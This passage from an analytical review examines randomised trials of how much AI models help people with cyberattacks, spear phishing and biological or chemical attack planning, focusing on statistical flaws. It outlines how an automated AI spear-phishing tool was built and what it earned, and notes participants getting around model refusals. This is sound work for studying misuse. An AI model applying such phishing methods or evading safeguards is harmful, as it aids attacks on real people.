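Novices who completed a challenge did so "2.2 times faster" with AI. This looks like a time ratio of 0.45, close to the 0.44 among freelancers who finished the Copilot trial. However, although novices were randomly assigned to receive AI, it may have changed which of them finished. Those who finished with AI may therefore differ from those who finished without it, which is the problem random assignment was meant to prevent.

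A hypothetical trial shows how large the error can be. Each group has 100 novices and an eight-hour limit. Ten people in each group are able enough to finish in six hours, whether or not they have AI. Another 18 can finish only with AI, and they do so in one hour by following its instructions. The average time among finishers is six hours without AI. With AI it is:

(10 × 6 + 18 × 1) ÷ 28 = 2.8 hours

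AI affects only how many people succeed. It has saved no time for anyone who could have finished without it, even though finishers with AI appear to be 2.2 times as fast as those without it.

The error can also hide a real gain in speed. In the earlier calculation for the 12-hour task, the finishers' times showed a saving of 8% instead of 25%.

Researchers can calculate the range of possible speedups if they assume that AI never prevents anyone from finishing. In the hypothetical trial, 10% of the comparison group finished, so ten of the 28 finishers with AI would have finished without it, but researchers cannot tell which ten from the finishing times alone. AI made them six times as fast if they were the fastest ten, who took one hour each, and did not speed them up at all if they were the slowest ten, who took six hours each.

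A better method is to compare everyone who started. If researchers count people who fail as having used all eight hours, the averages in the hypothetical trial are 7.8 hours without AI and 6.5 hours with it. These averages mix speed with success, so researchers need to report the success rates too, but they compare the full groups that were randomly assigned. Researchers can also plot the share of each group that has finished by each hour. Meta's log-rank test compared groups in this way, so its analysis was sounder in this respect than a comparison of finishers, despite the trial's weaker design.

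The figure of 1.4 for technical participants is probably less distorted. AI raised their completion rate on the easiest chain by only 5 points, so the people who finished with AI may have been more similar to those who finished without it. This isn't certain, because AI could have helped some people finish and caused a similar number to fail.

### An experiment on spear phishing

Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person, using details about that person's life or work. In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 recipients, mostly students and others connected with universities, to one of four kinds of email. The recipients had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" and learned the real purpose afterwards. Every link led to a harmless survey.

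The first group received ordinary spam, which the researchers had toned down until email providers stopped blocking it. The second received an email that human experts wrote using established principles of persuasion. For the third, an automated tool searched for public information about each person and wrote a personal email with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fourth group's emails came from the same tool, but the researchers checked them and could edit them. The headline click rates were 12%, 54%, 54% and 56%, in that order.

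| Email | Click rate | Compared with ordinary spam | Compared with the experts' email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 11.5% | | |
| Human experts | 54.2% | +42.7 points (ratio 4.7) | |
| AI alone | 53.8% | +42.3 points (ratio 4.7) | −0.4 points (ratio 1.0) |
| AI with human checks | 56.0% | +44.5 points (ratio 4.9) | +1.8 points (ratio 1.0) |

The uplift is very large for a criminal who would otherwise send generic spam, but there is none for one who can already write like an expert. Human checks also added almost nothing. The researchers changed the text of 48% of the emails they checked, but most changes affected only one or a few words.

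With about 25 people in each group, the experiment gives strong evidence that the AI emails beat ordinary spam but weak evidence that they did as well as the experts' email. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between AI alone and the experts runs from roughly −28 to +27 points. An equivalence test would need more than 400 people in each group to rule out differences larger than ten points.

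A formatting mistake adds to the uncertainty. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link covered several lines of text instead of a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who received the email as intended. If 38% were the true click rate for the correct version, AI would have beaten the experts by 15 points. The samples are too small to establish that rate, and Heiding and colleagues point out that the difference between the two versions could be chance.

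Heiding and colleagues randomised the recipients of the emails instead of the attackers, so the experiment measures how well the emails worked, not what a novice could have achieved with a chatbot. They estimate that the tool took about 260 hours to develop, and they warn that downloading a model and prompting it would not produce the same system. Recipients had also told the researchers their field and where they studied or worked, which made it easier for the tool to find the right person. The tool found accurate and sufficient information in 88% of cases.

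#### The saving in cost

If AI only equals an expert's click rate, it can help the expert only by reducing the time or money spent on each email. Two of the researchers tried to match the tool by hand for four people. They needed 34 minutes per email, with about 23 spent researching the person and 10 writing. Checking and correcting the tool's work took 2 minutes 41 seconds per email, which is 92% less time. Fully automated emails took no human time and cost about four cents each.

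Heiding and colleagues then estimated what a criminal would earn. They assumed that a successful attack brings in $136 and, in their middle case, that 2.35% of clicks result in a successful attack. For someone who could otherwise earn the global average wage, they estimated a profit of $98 an hour with full automation and $1.20 an hour for the human experts.

This comparison probably exaggerates the saving. It assumes the experts spend 30 minutes on each email, but in the experiment they wrote one email for all 24 recipients. That is 1.25 minutes per recipient, which the same formula converts to a profit of about $80 an hour. AI is still more profitable, but by about a fifth instead of a factor of 80.

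A single email worked well here because the recipients had so much in common. It offered a place on an interdisciplinary research project, which would appeal to many people at a university but to few employees of a typical company. The large saving therefore applies to attacks on mixed groups, where each person needs a different message. Even then, a criminal has to recover the cost of building the tool, which Heiding and colleagues put at $16,120. They estimate that AI becomes more profitable than expert work once a campaign has about 5,000 targets.

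The experiment ended when someone clicked, but a criminal would still have to obtain a password or a payment. The researchers found no credible estimate of how often that happens, so they used figures from legitimate marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry. The estimated profits would rise or fall almost in proportion to this rate, so the dollar amounts are much less certain than the ranking of the methods.

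### Hacking contests

Contests attract far more people than trials do, but their participants choose whether to use AI. In November 2025, Hack The Box held a 72-hour capture-the-flag contest with 36 challenges. Among the teams that attempted at least one challenge, 120 used AI agents under human supervision and 958 competed without AI. Of the AI teams, 87 (73%) solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 (46%) of the human-only teams.

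The agents may not have caused all of this roughly 27-point difference, because a team that can connect an agent to a contest platform and supervise it for three days may already be better than average.

SecurityBrief described the 4.1-fold advantage of elite teams with AI as extra tasks completed, but in Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025*, the company's own briefing on the results, it is a difference in speed. The advantage in the share of challenges solved was smallest among the strongest teams:

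| Teams, by final rank | Solve rate with AI ÷ solve rate without | Speed with AI ÷ speed without |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.7 | 4.1 |

The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. No AI team solved three of the challenges.

The ratio of 3.2 exaggerates the AI teams' advantage. Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that very few teams solved. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 60% of the time, against 50% for human-only teams, and a second 5% of the time, against 1%. The ratios are 1.2 and 5, which average 3.1, but the AI teams solve only about 1.3 times as many challenges overall.

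Hack The Box also reports that the advantage peaked at medium difficulty, with a ratio of 3.89. This finding, too, depends on measuring the advantage as a ratio. AI teams solved 42.6% of the very easy challenges and human-only teams solved 19.1%, a gap of 23.5 points. On the easy challenges, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%, which is a higher ratio but a gap of only 14.2 points. If the measure is extra successful attacks, the agents made more difference on the very easy challenges than on the easy ones.

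Sorting teams by their final rank is also a problem because AI may have changed the rank. An average team that reached the top 5% with an agent's help counts as elite. Teams near the top of the same ranking also have similar scores by definition, so the gap in solve rates would tend to shrink there even if agents helped every team equally. To find out who benefits most, researchers need a measure of skill from before the contest.

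The speeds have the same weakness as RAND's, since Hack The Box used the median time among teams that solved each challenge. Accounts also differ on whether AI teams were faster or slower on average. The briefing puts AI teams 43% ahead across all solving teams, whereas Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as slightly slower. SecurityBrief reports that the weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

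In both the contest and the RAND trial, success rates rose more for less skilled people, but the results on speed differ. In RAND's trial, the novices who finished sped up more than the technical participants, while in the contest the top teams sped up most. One plausible reason is that supervising an agent takes skill. An expert can see that an agent is on the wrong track and stop it, but a beginner may let it continue for hours. This would matter less in RAND's trial, where participants used chatbots, which wait for the user after every answer. Both speed comparisons are weak, however, so the difference between them may not be real.

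Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* covers a second contest, held for company security teams in 2026. Of the top 25 teams, 17 had a registered agent account, compared with 16 of the next 75. Hack The Box cautions that this does not prove the agents caused the better results, and well-prepared teams may have been more likely to register one. Agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of all flags in the contest, but that figure would not include any help human members got from AI while using their own accounts.

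## Biology trials of knowledge and planning

Researchers can have people carry out a cyberattack on a practice network without harming anyone, but they cannot let volunteers make and release a dangerous pathogen. Many biology trials therefore measure only what people can find out and write down. Participants answer questions about laboratory work or plan an imaginary attack, some with a model and some without, and specialists usually grade the results.

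### Two early trials that found no clear effect

RAND ran an early trial of this kind with two models from the summer of 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) compared 12 teams of three people. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to plan a biological attack for one of four fictional groups. For each group, one randomly chosen team could use only the internet, and two others could also use a model.

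Four biologists and four security specialists rated the plans from 1 to 9 for biological or operational feasibility, discussed their disagreements and rated them again. A plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its two ratings (the square root of their product), which penalises a plan that is strong in one area and very weak in the other. One team scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, so its overall score was 2.37. An ordinary average would have been 2.88.

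Plans made with a model scored 3.30 on average and those made without one scored 3.52, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.64). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the team scores, runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. In their study for Amazon, Gupta and colleagues count a tenth of the scale's range as the smallest material gain, which is 0.8 points here. A trial would need about 20 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size, and RAND had eight teams with a model and four without.

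With so few teams, one unusual team can change the result. One of the four internet-only teams spent the first page of its plan disputing its scenario, and it scored lowest of the four. Mouton and colleagues also tested three teams outside the main comparison, all with a model. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they scored 1.25 and 2.12. The third, skilled at getting around refusals, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. That score was due mainly to its members' close reading of published research, and fewer graders scored the plan, without a group discussion. A team's membership appeared to affect its score more than access to a model did.

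Refusals also weakened the test. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to search engines. The other answered more often, but sometimes only after several attempts, and its users had to check its answers. The result therefore applies to two models from 2023 with safeguards in place, and is a poor guide to what they could have done without those safeguards.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial with GPT-4. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Each person worked alone for up to five hours on five tasks covering the stages from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. Each task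 concerned a different agent, so nobody could combine the answers into one plan.

Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which were model-assisted. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. Among students, the gains were 0.25 and 0.41 points. None of these gains was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests to reduce the risk of mistaking chance for an effect.

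The correction makes gains much harder to detect in a trial of this size. With 25 people in each group, a one-sided test at the 5% threshold has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations. At 0.1%, the gain has to be about 1.1 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. OpenAI acknowledged that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if total accuracy had been the only outcome. Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected to the correction for this reason. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", but its data are also consistent with a larger one.

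The scoring rule could also hide uplift. Participants who missed an early step in a section got no points for the more advanced steps after it. Walsh pointed out that someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. The rule makes some sense because an attack fails if any necessary step fails, but it creates a floor effect in which help with later steps goes unrecorded. A real attacker might also go back and correct the early mistake.

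Experts appeared to gain more than students, but the experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. Students had the ordinary version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get round its safeguards. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of safeguards.

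### Novices with several models

Later trials used stronger models and often gave people more time. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of hard biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Most of the researchers worked at the company Scale AI or the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Participants had between 90 minutes and 13 hours, depending on the problem. Participants with AI could consult several models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it was released, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants without AI could search the web but had to turn off AI summaries.

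Accuracy was about 5% among novices with search alone and just over 17% among those with models, a difference of about 12 percentage points. This is a large effect, and far too large to be chance. The headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio; the risk ratio is about 3.4.

| Problem set | Novices, search only | Novices with models | Experts, search only |
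|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| A coding task on DNA fragments | 17% | 78% | No data |
| A long virology task with a key paper supplied | 58% | 53% | No data |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four problem sets that experts also attempted. The exception was molecular biology, where experts scored 33% and the novices 25%. However, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90 on the three laboratory-skills sets, so the result does not show that a novice with a model is as capable as an expert given the same time. The comparison is still worrying for security, because an attacker can usually spend 90 minutes on a question.

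Ten of the novices had no scientific training. They worked through the six sets of short problems, alternating between having models and not having them, so the results for six of the eight sets come from the same ten people. Their many answers make the estimate more precise for them, but ten people are a weak basis for predicting how much others would gain. The other 47 novices had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task each and were randomly assigned to do it with or without models. Some participants also had experience of testing language models, so they may have used them better than most novices would.

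On the long virology task, models made no significant difference. All participants had received the scientific paper that documented the method and had time to study it. Scale AI thinks this probably reduced the benefit of having a model, because participants no longer had to find the right source. If so, a model helps people who don't know where to look much more than it helps people who already have the right paper. The evidence for this explanation is limited, because only about 15 people did the task and their instructions accidentally left out a required part. A trial that randomised access to both the paper and the models would test this explanation directly.

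Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting round safeguards. They infer that current safeguards hardly reduce misuse. But this figure comes from an automated analysis of what people wrote about their work, so it includes anyone who had difficulty but didn't mention it. The same analysis recorded "LLM refusal" for 22% of participants in the search-only condition, who had no model to refuse them, which suggests that its labels are unreliable. The tasks were also test questions, which models may refuse less often than requests for help planning an attack.

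Models made people more confident as well as more accurate. When participants said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without. If a plan needed five independent answers of this quality, all five would be right about 2% of the time with models and 0.5% without. A novice who cannot tell which answers are wrong has to find the errors by trying the answers out, and a written test does not include that stage.

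### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic's trials are closer to RAND's because participants write a whole plan. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The comparison group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Removing the safeguards avoids the refusals that hampered RAND's teams, but it overstates how much the public version would help.

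The trial for the Claude 4 models had only eight to ten people in each group, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Anthropic recruited them through two contracting firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no human trials for the six other developers it assessed, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 trial the year before.

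| Model | Participants | Average score without it | Average score with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | Non-experts | 25% | About 43%* | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Non-experts | 25% | 63% | 2.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Biologists with doctorates | | | 1.97 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Biologists with doctorates | 37% | 64% | 1.7* |

*Calculated from the other figures in the row.

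The online primer *Claude 4* gives the scores for Opus 4 as 25% ± 13 and 63% ± 13, and Anthropic's threshold for concern as a ratio of 2.8. If ±13 is the standard deviation among nine people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.8. If it is a 95% margin of error for each average, the interval is wider. Either way, the trial cannot show whether the model is above or below the threshold. Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out dangerous uplift and released Opus 4 with stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3. This was a sensible response to an uncertain result, because the company did not treat a lack of proof of danger as evidence of safety.

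The 1.97 figure comes from a virology task in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5. The fall in the table's ratios from 2.53 to 1.7 doesn't mean that newer models help less, because the later participants were biologists, who do better without a model, and they worked on different tasks. A ratio also has a lower maximum when the comparison group does well. With that group at 37%, perfect plans would give a ratio of 2.7, which is below the threshold Anthropic used for Opus 4.

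*Section 2*, an online guide to the charts in the system card, gives scores for the virology trial of Mythos Preview ranging from 0.27 for the comparison group to 0.68 for "agentic Mythos Preview". This label may refer to the model working alone. If so, the gap between the two scores does not measure uplift.

Anthropic's graders also counted critical failures, the mistakes serious enough to make a plan fail. Plans written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 on average, compared with 6.6 for the older Opus 4.6. This count is more useful than the average score because one critical failure is enough to stop an attack. If failures occurred independently and at random, about 1.4% of plans that averaged 4.3 would have none, compared with 0.14% of plans that averaged 6.6. A sound plan would then be ten times as likely with the newer model, although nearly all plans would still fail. Real failures probably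 cluster in the weaker plans, so the share of sound plans could be higher with both models. Counting the plans with no critical failures would measure that share directly.

### Amazon's separation of writing from revising

The study by Gupta and colleagues is far larger, with 527 participants across the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. More than 7,000 people received invitations, and over 2,000 registered. Participants in the first three domains had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not finished a degree in the field. The researchers excluded complete beginners because they would be unlikely to act on a model's guidance, and experts because they might already be able to plan an attack. The nuclear domain had no minimum requirement.

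Participants received a fictional attacker's life story, motives, target and budget, and wrote a plan in the first person. The budget was $7,500 in three of the domains and $75,000 for the nuclear scenario, which involved smuggling material. In each domain, the researchers divided people into three groups:

| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Writes a plan with a search engine | Revises it with the model |
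| Control only | Writes a plan with a search engine | Does not return |
| Treatment only | Writes a plan with the model | Does not return |

The crossover group's first plans and the control-only group's plans together form the baseline for writing a plan from scratch. In each domain, that comparison has roughly 90 plans made without the model and 35 to 49 made with it. The crossover group's first plans are also the starting point for measuring how much the model improves an existing plan.

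Separating help with writing a plan from help with revising one makes sense because someone with a half-finished plan needs different help from someone who has nothing. In at least one domain, the model significantly improved plans of one kind and significantly worsened those of the other. In the radiological domain, technical specialists gave plans written with the model a 28% chance of delivering the weapon but revised plans only 17%, even though the people who revised had worked for ten hours in total and those who wrote with the model from the start had worked for six. One possible reason is that the people who revised kept the structure of a weak first draft and used the model to fix details. Specialists in terrorism and policing rated the revised plans higher, at 28% against 21% for plans written with the model.

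Sixty-seven specialists graded the plans. Two technical and two operational experts rated each plan, and more experts joined when the ratings were far apart. To keep the grading blind, staff first removed any remarks about what the model had told the participant. Graders judged each step as if the earlier ones had succeeded, so, unlike in OpenAI's trial, an early mistake did not cancel credit for later work.

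| Domain | Model-assisted plans rated expert level | Estimated chance of delivery | Past plots that reached that stage | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

The chance of delivery is the average estimate from whichever panel, technical or operational, was more pessimistic about the model-assisted plans. For the nuclear scenario, delivery means getting the material to its destination.

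A domain met the rule for material uplift only if both new and revised plans passed. Revised chemical plans improved on operational measures but not on technical ones, and the biological and nuclear domains showed no material uplift. The radiological domain met the rule, though Gupta and colleagues describe its gain mainly as help with the technical side of writing a new plan. They do not know why the model helped more in this domain, and they list the question as a priority for further work.

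The team also tested whether model-assisted plans were reliable enough to be dangerous, and radiological plans were again the only ones to pass in full. This result depends heavily on the threshold. The team compared the graders' estimates with the share of known plots in which attackers had used a weapon, which was 3 of 42 (7%) for radiological weapons and 214 of 387 (55%) for chemical ones. A radiological plan with a 20% chance of delivery would therefore pass easily, while a chemical plan with the same chance would fall far short. A low historical rate may show that a kind of attack is hard, which is a reason to be cautious about a high estimate from graders.

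In response to the radiological result, Amazon trained the model on examples of the requests that had produced the uplift and updated its content filter. When the team repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The published uplift therefore comes from a version that the public never received.

### What graders can tell from a plan

All these planning trials rely on specialists' opinions of plans that nobody will attempt. The Amazon data allow a rough check on such opinions. Technical specialists gave model-assisted chemical plans an 11% chance of delivering the weapon and the same chance of causing mass casualties. Taken literally, this means that nearly every successful delivery would harm at least 100 people. Of the 214 past chemical plots in which someone used an agent, 11 (5%) caused that many casualties. Some of those attackers may have wanted fewer victims, but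 the gap is so wide that the graders probably overestimated how often a successful delivery would cause mass casualties.

The two panels also disagreed about biological plans. Technical specialists put the chance of mass casualties at 2.6% on average, and operational specialists put it at 19.6%. If the technical specialists are right, the operational specialists overestimated the risk more than sevenfold, perhaps because they assumed the biology would work. Averaging the two estimates would hide this gap. Gupta and colleagues were right to use the lower estimate for their reliability test, because an attack succeeds only if both the science and the operation work.

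Grading procedures can affect scores more than access to a model does. In RAND's study, discussion among the graders lowered the average plan's score by more than half a point, over twice the 0.22-point difference between teams with and without a model. Anthropic also reported low reliability for a set of weapons knowledge questions that experts graded by hand, on which Claude Opus 4 scored slightly lower than two older models.

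Random assignment removes some of these problems. If graders are equally generous to both groups, the groups' ranking is still correct, but the measured effect may be too large or too small. Adding the same number of points to every plan lowers the ratio of the groups' scores without changing the percentage-point difference. Doubling every score doubles that difference and leaves the ratio unchanged.

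The comparison fails if graders respond to how models write. OpenAI noticed that answers written with GPT-4 were longer and contained more relevant details, but it could not tell whether the participants knew more or had just written more down. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people with models wrote answers about 38 words longer, with more step-by-step lists. This style can raise a completeness score without making a plan more likely to work. It can also reveal which plans are model-assisted, even after staff have removed every mention of a model. Researchers could check this by asking graders to guess which plans were model-assisted, or by having someone rewrite all the plans in the same style before grading.

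Even an accurate score measures only planning. OpenAI found that detailed methods and troubleshooting advice were already easy to find online, yet biological attacks have been rare. It suggested that laboratory access and practical expertise are more likely to be the bottleneck. Anthropic calls its written trials "imperfect proxies" because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence.

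Low scores do not guarantee safety either. A plan with a critical failure will not work as written, but an attacker who still has access to the model can ask it what went wrong and try again. These trials ended when participants submitted their plans, so they did not measure the effect of retrying. Researchers could test how well plan scores predict success by having specialists grade plans for a harmless laboratory procedure and then asking the people who wrote them to carry it out.

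## Biology trials in the laboratory

Few researchers have measured uplift by putting people in a laboratory, giving some of them a model and testing what they produce. The largest published trial comes from Active Site, a non-profit that studies what AI can do in biology. It ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025.

### How the Active Site trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes 153 participants, each with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. They were paid by the hour and could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

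The five tasks were micropipetting (measuring very small volumes of liquid), cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Together they resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. For safety, the researchers used low-risk materials and designed the tasks so that none used the product of another. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks (cell culture, cloning and virus production).

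Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could repeat a task as often as they liked.

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to have access to language models and 76 to have only the internet. The random numbers came from a public source at a time fixed in advance, so nobody could influence the assignment. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before being assigned, so a difference in training cannot explain a difference between the groups.

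Participants handed in their samples under secret codes. Two coordinators, who had no part in the assessment, mixed the samples from both groups before passing them on, so the people who tested the samples and analysed the data did not know who had used a model. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected how hard they tried.

The internet group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and journals, and could read online forums but not post on them. Firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. In a final survey, four members of this group admitted occasionally using AI, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

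The other group had the same internet access and could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available in the fifth week. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked requests are less likely to explain a weak result than in RAND's planning trial.

### The main result

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or increasing it to more than 2.5 times the rate without them. They are evidence against the fivefold effect that Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of the smallest uplift that would be worrying.

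With so few successes, one or two people can reverse the result. If two more members of the model group had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.18. The researchers had planned for much higher completion rates, and most specialists had forecast them, so the trial came close to a floor effect on its most important measure. The single tasks give more information:

| Task | Success with models | Success without | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
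|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1. Some tasks also depended on earlier ones. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, for example, so part of the gap in virus production comes from the gap in cell culture.

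### Planned and later analyses

The researchers registered the main outcome publicly before the trial began. They registered the full statistical plan during the trial, before they learned who had been in which group. They also changed some rules, and lowered the standard for virus production after the last session. They still did not know which group each sample came from, so they could not have chosen the changes to favour either group.

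The gain from models was clearest in cell culture. In the full sample, the difference was 14 percentage points (p = 0.059), just missing the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. A planned analysis also covered the 128 people who took part throughout, nearly all of whom attended at least 35 sessions. In this group, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a risk ratio of 1.28 (p = 0.025).

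The second analysis adds little to the first. In both, the model group had 11 more successes. The smaller sample leaves out 25 people, only four of whom had succeeded, and this alone makes the same gap look larger and more certain. Leaving people out could also bias the comparison, because a helpful or frustrating model could affect who keeps attending, so the full-sample figure is more trustworthy.

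The p-value of 0.059 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tests were one-sided, counting only differences in the models' favour, and the researchers did not correct for testing four tasks as secondary outcomes. If models had no effect and the four tests were independent, at least one would produce a p-value of 0.059 or lower about a fifth of the time.

People with models also finished cell culture about six days sooner, with an interval of one to eleven days. This comparison includes people who never succeeded, so it avoids the problem with comparing only finishers' speeds in RAND's cyber trial. But participants worked on several tasks at once, so part of the six-day difference may reflect the order in which they chose to do them.

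In an exploratory analysis, the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The share of people who reached a step was higher in the model group for every step except the final one in cloning. The steps are not independent, because a person has to pass the early ones to reach the later ones, and a group that gets ahead at the start tends to stay ahead. The result is therefore weaker evidence than an equally lopsided split in 22 coin flips, which would occur about once in 180,000 tries. When the researchers treated each person's furthest step as a single result, they put the probability that models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This pattern fits the "onboarding" uplift that Aguirre and colleagues suspected in cyberattack tasks, where AI mainly gets novices started.

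The researchers added the last analysis after seeing how few people succeeded. It combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which allowed for differences in people's skill and used the results on each task to help estimate the effects on the others. For a typical task of this kind, it estimated that access to language models multiplies success by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

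Combining the tasks makes sense only if language models affect them in similar ways. That is doubtful because the models seemed to help with cell culture but not with cloning, and the combined analysis predicted held-out data only slightly better than the separate one. The main outcome is the most trustworthy of these results because the researchers chose it in advance, but it provides little information about the size of the effect. The pooled figure is a reason to expect a modest benefit from the models of mid-2025, and its upper limit is some evidence against a very large one.

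### Tacit skill

One explanation for the small effect is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Examples include knowing how to keep cells free of contamination and how to judge by eye whether they are healthy. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, gives this explanation for the trial's result and concludes that the mental obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones.

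Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which supports this interpretation. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading a description. However, the ranking puts AI at a slight disadvantage, because participants split their AI use among three companies' products, while nearly all the popular videos are on one site.

The results for the individual tasks fit the explanation less well. Cell culture depends heavily on tacit skill, yet more than half of the internet group managed it, far more than the researchers had expected. It is also the task where models appeared to help most. Models gave no visible help with cloning, even though part of that task is pure computation.

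*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the term "tacit knowledge" groups together skills of very different difficulty. The paper estimates that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years of experience to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. It argues that the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills, and cites the roughly 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 as a sign of how many people acquire those skills.

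Most of those graduates had teachers, so their number is weak evidence about people working alone. The trial is a better test and supports half of the argument. In eight weeks without supervision, most novices learned to keep cells alive, but fewer than one in five succeeded at cloning or virus production.

A person who lacks the manual skill may also be able to have someone else do the laboratory work. *From Protocol to Pipette* points out that trained staff, or a commercial laboratory that runs experiments by robot, could carry out a procedure that a novice had designed with AI. This could remove most of the hands-on barrier, depending on how well those staff and companies check what they are asked to make. No uplift trial has measured how well they check.

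### Wrong answers that novices could not spot

The models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task. The model group requested its first materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate. Novices had little to check the models' answers against, so they could miss mistakes that an expert might have noticed.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that this problem was larger than the trial's own records suggested. Working with RAND, they compared participants' conversations with language models against their laboratory notebooks. Sixty people in the model group requested materials for cloning, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so nearly all the failures seemed to come from the hands-on work.

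Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, some right and some wrong. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used an unsuitable method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore be as high as 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied.

This matters for forecasting the effect of better models. If all 60 had received and followed correct advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the model group would have completed the task. Their success rate would have been 32%, compared with 18% in the internet group, and the risk ratio would have been about 1.75 instead of 0.85. This projection is optimistic, because people who chose correctly were probably also better at the laboratory work, but it shows that wrong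 advice alone could have hidden a considerable gain.

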